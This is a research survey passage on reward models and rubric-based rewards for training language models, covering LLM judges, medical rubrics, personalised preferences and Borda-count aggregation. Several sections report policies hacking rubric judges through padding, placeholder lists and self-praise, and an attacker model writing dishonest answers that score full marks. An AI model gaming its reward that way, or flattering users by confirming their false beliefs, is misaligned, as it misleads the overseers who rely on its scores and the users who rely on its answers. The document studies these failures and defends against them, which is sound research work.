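The best evidence that a judge's bad reasons make the policy worse comes from the 8-billion-parameter judges. The R-Align version and the version trained only on verdicts had nearly identical accuracy on all three benchmarks, but the R-Align version's reasons matched the references more often, and the policy trained with it scored 2.1 points higher. But R-Align also gave the judge access to explanations written by Gemini, a much stronger model. The policy could have improved because the judge learned the criteria Gemini emphasizes, whether or not the judge's earlier reasons were bad.

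The 14-billion-parameter judges are a counterexample. Training only on verdicts raised the share of mismatched reasons on all three benchmarks, yet the policy trained with the resulting judge scored slightly higher than the one trained with the original Qwen3-14B, at 59.4 against 59.1.

Lai and colleagues also report that, on HelpSteer3, the share of pairs with both a right verdict and a matching reason correlated at 0.95 with the policies' results, compared with only 0.37 for ordinary accuracy. Most of this difference comes from RRM-32B. Among the six judges in the table, the correlations calculated from the published figures are 0.90 and 0.81, respectively. Checking the reasons would have warned developers about RRM-32B, but for the other judges it added little to ordinary accuracy on this benchmark.

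The measure depends heavily on Gemini, which wrote the reference explanations and checked the matches. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rate of mismatched reasons of any model tested (2% to 6%), as expected, since it was compared with its own explanations. Lai and colleagues compared Gemini's checks with people's on 53 examples and found good agreement (an F1 score of 0.90). This is evidence that Gemini can compare two explanations, but it doesn't show that its references gave the real reasons for people's preferences.

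The policy is trained on a judge's verdicts, not its reasons, so two judges that gave the same verdict on every answer would train identical policies, even if one judge reasoned badly. Bad reasoning matters because it predicts wrong verdicts later, when the policy starts writing answers unlike those in the benchmark. Raychev and colleagues point out that two judges that are wrong equally often can push a policy in different directions if they are wrong about different pairs, so the number of wrong verdicts isn't enough to predict the outcome.

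Spurious correctness could also explain why Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judges trained worse policies. GRPO rewarded those judges only for their verdicts, and the same kind of training made Qwen3-14B's reasons worse. Raychev and colleagues consider it possible that their judges learned reasoning that worked on Reddit stories but not on the stories the policies wrote later in training, though they didn't check the reasoning. They mention another 2026 study, *Outcome Accuracy Is Not Enough*, which supervises the consistency of a judge's rationale, but they didn't test that remedy. A direct test would measure how often each judge agreed with the gold judge on the policies' own stories as training went on. Raychev and colleagues tried to reconstruct these agreement rates from their records, but couldn't reliably match the two judges' verdicts on the same story pairs.

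## Rubric rewards in medicine, science and writing

The judges that Lai and colleagues tested often picked the better answer for the wrong reason. A rubric makes this harder, because the judge has to mark each listed criterion separately.

### Why developers turned to rubrics

No fixed check can grade advice about a sick child, which may be right on one point, wrong on another and omit a third. An ordinary reward model can score such advice, but *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that these models tend to pick up superficial features such as length and formatting, and need large numbers of comparisons. The problem is worse where expertise matters, because a labeller without medical training can tell which of two answers is clearer but not which dose is safe. With a rubric, a doctor writes down the safe dose once, and a language model only has to check whether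 each answer gives it.

Rubrics can also supplement a fixed check. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics for mathematics that penalise spurious reasoning steps.

Developers first used rubrics mainly for testing. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, consists of 5,000 medical conversations, most of them written by language models. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a similar Chinese test, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench, with a median of 11 per conversation. The physicians came from 60 countries, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Each criterion carries positive or negative points, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains, and GPT-4.1 normally marks the responses.

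Language models can grade responses against these criteria about as reliably as doctors do. *MeditronFO* (2026) tested Google's Gemma 4 31B on 29,511 judgements that physicians had also made. Its F1 agreement with individual physicians was 0.698, compared with 0.672 among the physicians themselves. But changing the grader changes the scores, by amounts that vary with the type of criterion, so HealthBench results from different graders aren't comparable.

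### From a medical test to a training reward

Gunjal and colleagues turned rubrics into rewards for reinforcement learning. If criterion $j$ has weight $w_j$, and $c_j$ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Suppose a rubric for a question about a child's fever gives 5 points for saying when to seek emergency care, 3 for a safe dose of medicine and 2 for advice about fluids. An answer that meets only the first and third criteria earns (5 + 2)/10, or 0.7. If the judge wrongly credits the dose as well, the reward rises to 1.0. A fully correct answer also earns 1.0, so the reward doesn't train the model to favor it over the flawed one.

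Gunjal and colleagues had two OpenAI models, o3-mini and GPT-4o, write rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, using reference answers as a guide. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In one version, the judge marked each criterion and a formula combined the marks. In another, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single score from 1 to 10. The single score worked best overall. Compared with a judge that scored answers without a rubric, it produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

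GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so the gain on HealthBench may partly reflect qualities that this judge overrates. The GPQA-Diamond result avoids this problem because that benchmark's questions have known answers. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

A second experiment trained the policy on part of HealthBench and tested it on 1,000 other conversations from it.

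| What the policy learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's score, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Much of the improvement came from expert knowledge. Showing the judge a reference answer raised the score by about eight points, and turning that answer into a rubric added another four. Rubrics written by physicians did no better than those a model wrote from reference answers.

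### Separating the judge's errors from the rubric's omissions

Three of the same researchers later helped study how a policy can exploit this kind of reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science prompts, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger gpt-oss-120b as the judge. They used a panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) only to check the results. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while gpt-oss-120b agreed on 92% in both fields.

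The study makes two comparisons. First, the training judge and the panel grade the same answers against the same rubric, so a difference between their grades suggests an error by the judge. Second, the panel compares the trained policy's answers with the untrained model's, once with the rubric and once without it. If the panel's preference reverses, the rubric probably omits something important.

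To track the judge's errors, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the policy had earned credit for since the previous test, 25 training steps earlier, and measured what share of that credit, by weight, all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science, with no upward trend.

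This share reflects judge inconsistency as well as learned exploitation. An inconsistent judge wrongly credits some criteria at every test, and these errors make up more of the new credit once real improvement slows. But quality did fall on HealthBench, where the medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with gpt-oss-120b kept improving.

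The judges made three kinds of error. In 36% of errors, they accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion with several requirements. In 35%, they credited something the answer only implied or left unsupported. In the other 29%, they accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of the specific claim. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as gpt-oss-120b, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions.

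Running three frontier models on every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a check that needs no judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt. The researchers then calculate how probable the policy finds each answer with and without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \text{average per token of } \big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x, \text{rubric})\big]$$

If the policy already writes as the rubric requires, giving it the rubric makes little difference, and $\Delta$ is close to zero. In each of the four main runs, $\Delta$ correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 or higher, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. Developers could therefore use $\Delta$ to decide when to stop training.

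Better judging didn't fix the omissions. In the medical run with gpt-oss-120b, the panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

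The rubrics' weights may explain this. About 90% of the total weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and less than 9% rewarded being correct or leaving something out. HealthBench's own criteria have a similar split, 76% to 23%. A rubric's author can list the facts an answer should mention, but not every way it could mislead or ramble.

This evidence is correlational, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once. The panel may also simply prefer shorter answers, though that wouldn't explain the study's finding that the trained policy's answers also contained more incorrect claims.

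### Planting a bias in the judge

In ordinary training, it is hard to tell which of a judge's biases a policy has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore introduced one bias at a time. They added 0.5 to the rubric score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as self-praise, and tracked the score with and without this bonus.

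A 4-billion-parameter policy scored 42.8 on HealthBench before being trained on it. Training raised the score to 47.4 without the self-praise bonus but lowered it to 36.1 with the bonus. The policy's WritingBench score fell from 4.5 to 4.1 without the bonus and to 3.3 with it.

The policy began to exploit some biases much sooner than others. On instruction-following tasks, it started exploiting a bonus for certain words at about step 116 and a bonus for self-praise at about step 478. Early in training, the favoured words were slightly more common in good answers than in bad ones, while self-praise was less common in good answers. A bias towards something good answers already tend to contain is therefore easier for a policy to find, and probably harder for developers to notice. Two of the eight planted biases led to no hacking during the runs.

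### Quality beyond the training prompts

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical or science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the medical models on HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations, and the science models on ResearchQA, a set of research questions. The models hadn't trained on either test. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, supplied the gold score.

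The largest medical policy's gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave the same answers kept rising, to 72%. In science, the gold score fell by about 22 points from a peak of 67.5%. Gao and colleagues had found the same rise and fall with learned reward models. The training reward did not reflect the decline, averaging 98% in medicine and 95% in science late in training. By then, many answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

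Rubric dropout leaves out random criteria at each training step. It scores all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores remain comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion earns nothing on steps where that criterion is left out.

Suppose two answers each beat their group's average by one point, before GRPO rescales the scores. One gets its whole lead from a single criterion, and the other gains 0.1 points on each of ten. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being left out, both leads average 0.5 points, but the standard deviation is 0.5 for the first and about 0.16 for the second. Training therefore gets a steadier signal from answers that are better in many ways. Yang and colleagues offer this explanation only as intuition.

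Leaving out half the criteria raised the 8-billion-parameter policies' average gold score over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. In medicine, leaving out 60% did slightly worse than leaving out none, and giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers lowered the score to 27.0%, perhaps because it increased the optimization pressure on criteria the policy was already exploiting.

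Dropout mainly slowed the decline. Peak scores were similar with and without it, and the ordinary science policy scored ten points higher at its peak than the dropout policy did later on. Stopping at the peak would have helped more than dropout, where gold scores are available to locate the peak.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout because one copy often remains when the other is dropped. If each of two copies has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together solves this and improved the gold score further in both fields and at all three model sizes.

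### Rubrics for questions without an answer

Language models now write many of the rubrics used in training. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, tested whether such rubrics would reward a dishonest answer. Each task supplies a few documents and asks for a conclusion they can't support, which an honest answer has to point out. A model writes a rubric from the question and the documents. An attacker, Claude Opus 5, reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score highly. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then scores this answer and a prepared honest one. The rubric counts as exploited if the attacker's answer scores at least as high as the honest one and breaks written rules about what the evidence allows.

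One task was to give the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents included no trials on preventing infection and no such probability. Under a rubric written by Claude Sonnet, "0.0%" earned full marks on one criterion, as if a lack of trials meant a lack of effect. The attacker's answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

Across 150 tasks, the attacker exploited rubrics from each of 11 models, least often Claude Opus 5's (8% of the time) and most often GPT-5.4-mini's (26%). On 45 tasks chosen because other rubrics had already failed on them, the range was 36% to 98%. Asking the rubric writer to reward faithful use of the evidence helped only partly, lowering the rate on these tasks from 36% to 22% for Opus 5 and from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5.

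Rubrics based on the written rules were never exploited on the same tasks. This is partly because the final check used the same rules, but it also suggests that the judge could apply a sound rubric when given one.

The rates depend heavily on which model checks the rules. When Qin and colleagues kept one set of 45 rubrics, answers and scores fixed and changed only the checker, the rate was 33% with Opus 5, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The 8–26% range came from tests with Opus 5, so it may be too low. The test also didn't train a policy. A policy in training usually can't read the rubric as the attacker did, but it gets many more attempts.

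### Grouping the criteria

The other remedies of 2026 change how the reward combines criteria, what it counts, or the criteria themselves. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter policy's score on HealthBench's detailed criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1 after standard rubric training, but its score on a separate set of physicians' criteria, which test whether the answer gets the key decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Told "My baby has a fever", the trained policy wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. The paper attributes this drop to the weighted sum, which lets a policy make up for missing the most important point by meeting easier criteria.

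The proposed remedy, ProRubric, puts related criteria into groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a failure condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit. In the fever example, grouping the emergency advice with the dose would cut the reward from 0.7 to 0.2 for an answer that omits the dose.

ProRubric raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8 without lowering the score on the detailed ones. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them gave 34.9, so most of the gain came from the grouping. Having the judge give one score for the whole rubric, as in Gunjal and colleagues' best version, did about as well as ProRubric, at 36.7. Making the answers 42% shorter hardly helped. None of these methods brought the policy back to the untrained model's 54.1.

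Grouping also makes a judge's mistakes change the reward more. If the judge wrongly credits the missing dose, the reward rises from 0.2 to 1.0 with grouping, but only from 0.7 to 1.0 without it. A grouped criterion also has several requirements, and Mahmoud and colleagues' judges often made mistakes on criteria like that.

Standard rubric training lowered scores on a common measure of how well answers suited the request by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing. Two judges working without a rubric also preferred the trained writing policy almost every time. Possibly this is because extra material can be worked into a story or an essay, but makes the important point harder to find in medical advice. Raychev and colleagues' results with story judges are a reason not to rely only on model ratings of writing.

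### Counting unnecessary and false sentences

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, point out that a standard rubric reward measures only recall, the share of the desired content that an answer includes. Their method, FORK, also measures precision, the share of the answer's sentences that are both necessary and factually correct. The reward is a weighted harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either one is very low. To judge necessity, FORK gives each criterion one point of credit and divides it among the sentences that address it. Four sentences with the same content get a quarter of a point each, and a sentence with too little credit counts as unnecessary.

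The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter policy trained on medical prompts, with GPT-5.4 as the grader. The fourth column shows how often GPT-5.4, judging without the rubric, preferred the trained policy's answers to the untrained model's.

| Reward | Recall | Precision | Preferred to untrained model | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 |
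| Standard rubric | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Rubric plus two general criteria | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| One overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| FORK | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

The two general criteria required every part of the answer to be necessary and correct. Including them in the rubric barely helped, probably because they were only two items on a list that mostly rewarded adding more content. FORK applies the same two standards to every sentence, but it depends on a judge to recognise false or unnecessary ones. The judge that Ryu and colleagues chose for training correlated only 0.53 with three frontier models on necessity, when asked about it directly, and 0.70 on factual correctness.

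### Attacking a rubric before training

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for omissions in rubrics before training begins. One model writes a flawed answer that meets every criterion, a second confirms the flaw, and a third revises the rubric to catch it. This repeats for up to seven rounds. In one example, a rubric requires only that an answer name Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks. The revised rubric also checks where the answer places Paris.

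On nine sets of answer pairs, the repaired rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the unrepaired ones and 74.0% for the best rival method. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible flaws instead of writing out flawed answers. Policies trained with the repaired rubrics got the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all those that corrected for length or style. These tests used general requests, so they don't show whether the method would solve the problems in medicine. If the second model confirms a flaw that isn't real, the mistake can end up in the rubric.

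ProRubric, FORK and RubricArmor could in principle be used together, since one changes how the criteria are combined, one adds a penalty and one rewrites the criteria. But a policy can still exploit whatever the judge doesn't detect.

### Rubrics compared with a single preference score

In Ryu and colleagues' results, the policy trained on one overall preference was almost as popular with the grader as FORK's (65.4% against 68.0%), but it covered less of the content in the rubrics. The comparison favours the preference reward, because the judge that supplied it was told to consider the rubric and compared each answer with the untrained model's, much as the final test did. The policy trained on the standard rubric covered the most content, but its answers were by far the least popular. Rubrics therefore give developers more control over what an answer includes, but a rubric reward that doesn't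 penalise padding and errors can be worse than a single preference score.

Rubrics also help weaker judges. When Gunjal and colleagues had models of various sizes choose between a physician-approved answer and an altered copy, a rubric improved accuracy at every size, and most for the smallest models. And researchers can use a rubric to see where a reward went wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues could count how often a judge gave credit when only half of a requirement was met, because each mark referred to a written criterion. A preference score isn't tied to written criteria in this way.

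The reward still depends on what the rubric's author thought to include and on what the judge can verify. The evidence for the remedies is also limited, because these studies mostly used language models to grade the trained policies, and these models may share the training judge's mistakes.

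## One score for users who want different things

Even a good rubric may not suit everyone, because people who ask the same question may need different things. A lawyer and a teenager who both ask what armed robbery is need different answers, and both answers can be correct. An ordinary reward model takes only the prompt and the answer as input, so it gives an answer the same score no matter who asked.

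### Four good answers to four requests

In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested whether reward models change their scores when a request makes clear what the user wants. They started with existing prompts for chat, writing, reasoning and safety. Language models wrote four answers to each prompt, varying the formality, length, technical level, objectivity and structure. A model then read all four answers and wrote a new request for each, describing a situation in which that answer would be best. With two paraphrases of each request, each of the 1,097 instances has four answers and 12 requests. Programs checked the answers to mathematics and coding problems, language models reviewed the quality of every instance, and people inspected a fifth of the instances.

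One instance has four requests about armed robbery. Someone preparing legal documents asks for a precise definition, and the matching answer is two formal sentences. Someone planning a safety workshop for teenagers gets a long, chatty answer. The other two requests are for the basics without jargon and for a detailed legal analysis.

Suppose a reward model favors thorough, formal answers. Whatever the request, it gives the detailed analysis 2.0, the short definition 1.2, the basic explanation 0.8 and the chatty answer 0.4 (the scores are invented). It ranks the detailed analysis first for all four requests and is right once. It also gets exactly half of the pairs right, because for any two answers, one request calls for the first and another for the second. A reward model can't raise its accuracy here by scoring general writing quality, whereas RewardBench 2 mostly tests a single standard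 of quality.

RMGAP also measures how often a reward model puts all four answers in the same order for all three phrasings of a request. The invented reward model would score 100% because its order doesn't depend on the request, so consistency means little without accuracy. The table compares such a fixed order with some of the 24 systems Zhou and Li tested.

| Scorer | Pairs right | Best of four right | Same order for all phrasings |
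|---|---|---|---|
| Any fixed order (calculated) | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3 235B, ranking all four | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking all four | 67.8% | 46.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, yes-or-no verdict | 66.8% | 43.8% | 34.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, score out of ten | 52.5% | 29.2% | 42.3% |

Even the best systems picked the wrong answer about half the time. The large judges were no more accurate than an 8-billion-parameter reward model, and their rankings were much less stable. Some of this instability may come from position bias, because the test shuffled the answers before the judges ranked them. Scores out of ten often tie, and RMGAP counts a tie as a mistake. The judges' instructions also covered relevance, accuracy and usefulness but not the reader or the style, so a better prompt might improve their results.

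Zhou and Li give no human result, so it is unclear how high a perfect reader would score. The request for a legal analysis of armed robbery also asks about criminals' tactics, which the matching answer barely covers, so some of the apparent mistakes may be flaws in the labels. Zhou and Li didn't test whether a better score on RMGAP leads to a better policy.

### Long answers and counselling

A reward model that judges one kind of text well may not judge another kind well. Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Long-form RewardBench*, tested more than 20 reward models on long answers, mostly by having them pick the best of four. GPT-4o's scores and Gemini 2.5 Pro's checks determined the right answers, except in mathematics. A 3-billion-parameter Skywork model had the highest average score, 74.9%, and a 70-billion-parameter model from Ai2 averaged 74.4%. The Skywork model scored 87.5% on general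 questions but only 57.3% on answers based on retrieved documents, while Ai2's model scored 59.7% on general questions and 77.5% on retrieval-based answers. A developer who chose by the average could easily pick the wrong model for a particular use.

Huang and colleagues also trained classifiers, which return a number, and generative judges on the same 30,000 preference pairs, sorted into four groups by length. The classifiers did about equally well whichever group they trained on, while the judges did better after training on longer answers. Huang and colleagues conclude that classifiers generalise better. That holds for length, but the judges' accuracy also depended heavily on whether they were built on Qwen or Llama. Among existing systems, judges did better in mathematics, where Gemini 2.5 Flash got 90.2% and most classifiers got about 70%.

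In another test, Huang and colleagues hid false or harmful statements in answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. GPT-4o missed more of them as the answers grew longer, especially those in the middle. A Skywork classifier handled longer answers better but was best at catching statements near the end. The test included only one model of each type, so the difference may be specific to those two models.

*PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on counselling that runs over six sessions, where a good reply may depend on what the client said in an earlier session. It used 118 cases of cognitive behavioural therapy, some real and some simulated. The right reply is the one the counsellor gave in the original case. Language models wrote the wrong replies under instructions to do subtle harm, such as judging the client. These instructions were based on 21 kinds of bad experience that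 therapy clients have reported. Three practitioners checked 200 pairs and agreed with the labels 86%, 92% and 94% of the time.

The best reward model, which Ai2 built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, scored the counsellor's reply higher in 86.5% of pairs and ranked it first among five candidates 67.0% of the time. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached only 73.1% and 45.6% on the same two measures, although it scores higher than Ai2's model on RewardBench 2.

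The evidence that PRMB's scores predict practical results is weak. Zhou and colleagues had reward models choose among 16 replies and measured how closely each chosen reply resembled one reference reply from a counsellor. They used BERTScore, which compares texts by a language model's representations of their words. The resulting ranking of reward models correlated at 0.70 with PRMB and 0.63 with RewardBench 2, a difference that means little with so few reward models. A reply can also be good therapy without resembling the reference. PRMB treats counsellors' replies as correct, so a reward model that favours text like theirs will do well on both PRMB and the BERTScore comparison.

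### How one score settles a disagreement

Unlike RMGAP, ordinary preference data doesn't include what each user wants, and the reward model usually has no information about who made each choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. They prove that fitting one Bradley–Terry score to everyone's choices ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of people who prefer it to another answer.

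The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, and a separate score for each answer. With $n$ answers, the slope of the loss is zero when every answer $y$ satisfies

$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{z \neq y} \sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{z \neq y} P(y \succ z)$$

The left side is the average win rate that the model predicts for $y$, and the right side is the Borda count of $y$. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the ranking by score must match the ranking by Borda count.

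Suppose 60% of users rank answer A over B over C, and 40% rank B over C over A.

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most users prefer A to B, but B gets the highest score. Solving the equations with A's score set to zero gives about 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. The reward model then predicts that 58% of users prefer B to A, when only 40% do, and more data won't correct this error. If the starting policy gives A and B equally often, the best policy with a $\beta$ of 0.1 gives B about 21 times as often as A.

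B may still be the better choice, since everyone ranks it first or second and 40% of users rank A last. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable answers, which critics consider a bias towards bland ones. We can't tell from the votes which choice does more good. If the majority value A at 1 and B at 0.9, and the minority value B at 1 and A at 0, B has the higher average value, at 0.94 against 0.6. If the majority instead value B at only 0.1, and the minority value A at 0.8, A leads by 0.92 to 0.46. C's values can be set so that every user ranks the three answers the same way in both cases, which makes the comparisons identical.

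Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. These users would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. The chatbot learns not to mention the grants, and the students who needed the information lose far more than the other users gain. The researchers also warn against simply favouring whoever feels most strongly, because catering to extreme preferences could be dangerous.

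The result also depends on how many versions of each answer are sampled, which has nothing to do with what users want. If the sample includes three paraphrases of A, two of B and one of C, A gets the highest score, because C is a smaller share of the sample and B gains less from beating it. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to near-duplicates, though someone must decide which answers count as similar. Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model, and this would also make A win. A reweighted loss can enforce majority preferences too, according to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026).

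Users who understand the rule can manipulate it. If just over a third of the majority pretend to prefer C to B, B's Borda count falls below 60% and A wins. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists such manipulation among the expected failures of pooling, along with dissatisfied majorities and lost minority preferences.

The policy could also vary its answers. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) argues that a policy that always gives the same answer can't represent a population that has no consensus. If the policy gave A 60% of the time and B 40%, users would get their first choice 52% of the time but their last choice 24% of the time. With information about who was asking, it could give everyone their first choice.

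### Predicting what one person wants

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on 2,830 questions. Each came with some of the asker's earlier posts and a list of points the asker wanted covered. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered the points and another that avoided them. It was later asked to choose between the two without seeing the list, and was the most accurate of the existing reward models and judges, at 72% to 76% depending on the topic. With the list, its accuracy was 98% to 99%.

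The main results come from tests without the asker's earlier posts, so the models could not know most personal preferences. They beat guessing partly because some of the points were things almost anyone would want. In one example, a bored doctoral student asks whether to tell a supervisor, and the rejected answer never addresses that question. Raters also found the rejected answers slightly less helpful in general, at about 4.4 out of 5 compared with 4.9.

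Adding the raw posts made the reward models less accurate. When another model turned the posts into a predicted list of points, accuracy returned to its original level and sometimes exceeded it. Ma and colleagues also trained several personalised reward models, but an ordinary Bradley–Terry model with no description of the user beat all of them on all three topics. The benchmark has only one question per person, which puts methods that learn from repeated choices at a disadvantage.

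Ma and colleagues then used six reward models for best-of-16 selection and PPO, and a judge graded the results using the list of points. The table shows how well the benchmark's ranking of the reward models matched their ranking in use.

| Measure of agreement | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| NDCG, which gives most weight to the top places | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Weighted Kendall's τ | 0.34 | 0.48 |
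| Spearman's ρ | 0.26 | 0.37 |

These figures are higher than those for an earlier personalised benchmark, but the evidence is weak. A random ranking of six models would get an average NDCG of about 0.70. The values here are high mainly because one model, InternLM2 7B, came first on both the benchmark and the practical tests. A random ranking would match or beat the Spearman correlation for PPO about a quarter of the time. InternLM2 1.8B was the least accurate on the benchmark but came second in both practical tests.

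The PPO runs also had no KL penalty, and four of the six policies ended up worse than the untrained model on at least one topic. The PPO ranking may therefore partly reflect how well each reward model withstood optimisation without this penalty.

### Scoring for each user

The most direct remedy is to give the reward model information about the user. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* infers a hidden variable that describes the user, and both the reward model and the policy take it into account. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) writes user $i$'s score as

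$$r_i(x,y) = \phi(x,y)^{\top}\theta_i$$

where the features $\phi$ of an answer, such as its length or formality, are the same for everyone and only the weights $\theta_i$ are personal. A few choices may then be enough to estimate a new user's weights. In the example with three answers, the majority would get A and the minority B, so nobody would have to compromise.

The method requires developers to link several choices to the same person, which raises privacy concerns. If an anonymous population splits evenly between two answers, everyone may be indifferent, or there may be two opposed camps. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that anonymous pairwise choices can't identify such groups. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough under certain assumptions.

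A personal score could also make flattery worse. Pooled ratings, like those used in GPT-4o's flattering update, can teach a model that people like compliments, but a personal score can also teach it which of a user's false beliefs to confirm. This is more of a problem for facts and advice than for matters of style, such as those in RMGAP.

### Learning how much people disagree

Siththaranjan and colleagues keep a shared reward model but have it predict a distribution of scores for each answer. In one version, the distribution is normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, and the chance that a labeller prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ is

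$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large $s$ warns developers that people may be judging the answer by different standards, even if nobody recorded what those standards were. Developers can then avoid divisive answers by using a low point of the distribution as the score. At the 1% point, an answer with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2 scores about 0.5. One with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.0 scores about −0.8.

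They tested this on Anthropic's preference data, in which some labellers had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. An ordinary reward model trained on both sets preferred the harmful answer on 25.1% of jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into misbehaving. A distributional model that judged each answer by the 1% point of its predicted scores did so on 13.4%. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. When the same distributional model used the mean instead, it preferred the harmful answer on 32.1% of the prompts, so the improvement came from using the 1% point.

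Caution makes sense for dangerous requests, but for other requests it lets a small group block answers that most people find valuable. It would favour bland answers even more than the Borda count does. The distribution also comes from comparisons alone, so it can't reliably show how much each answer matters to the people who disagree about it.

### Following written principles

Developers can also judge answers by a written standard instead of average preferences, as they do with rubrics for expert domains. The standard can require a chatbot to mention financial aid to students who may need it, even if few labellers are such students, and can forbid flattery that users enjoy. People can read a published standard and object to it, whereas the Borda count settles disagreements even though nobody chose it as the rule.

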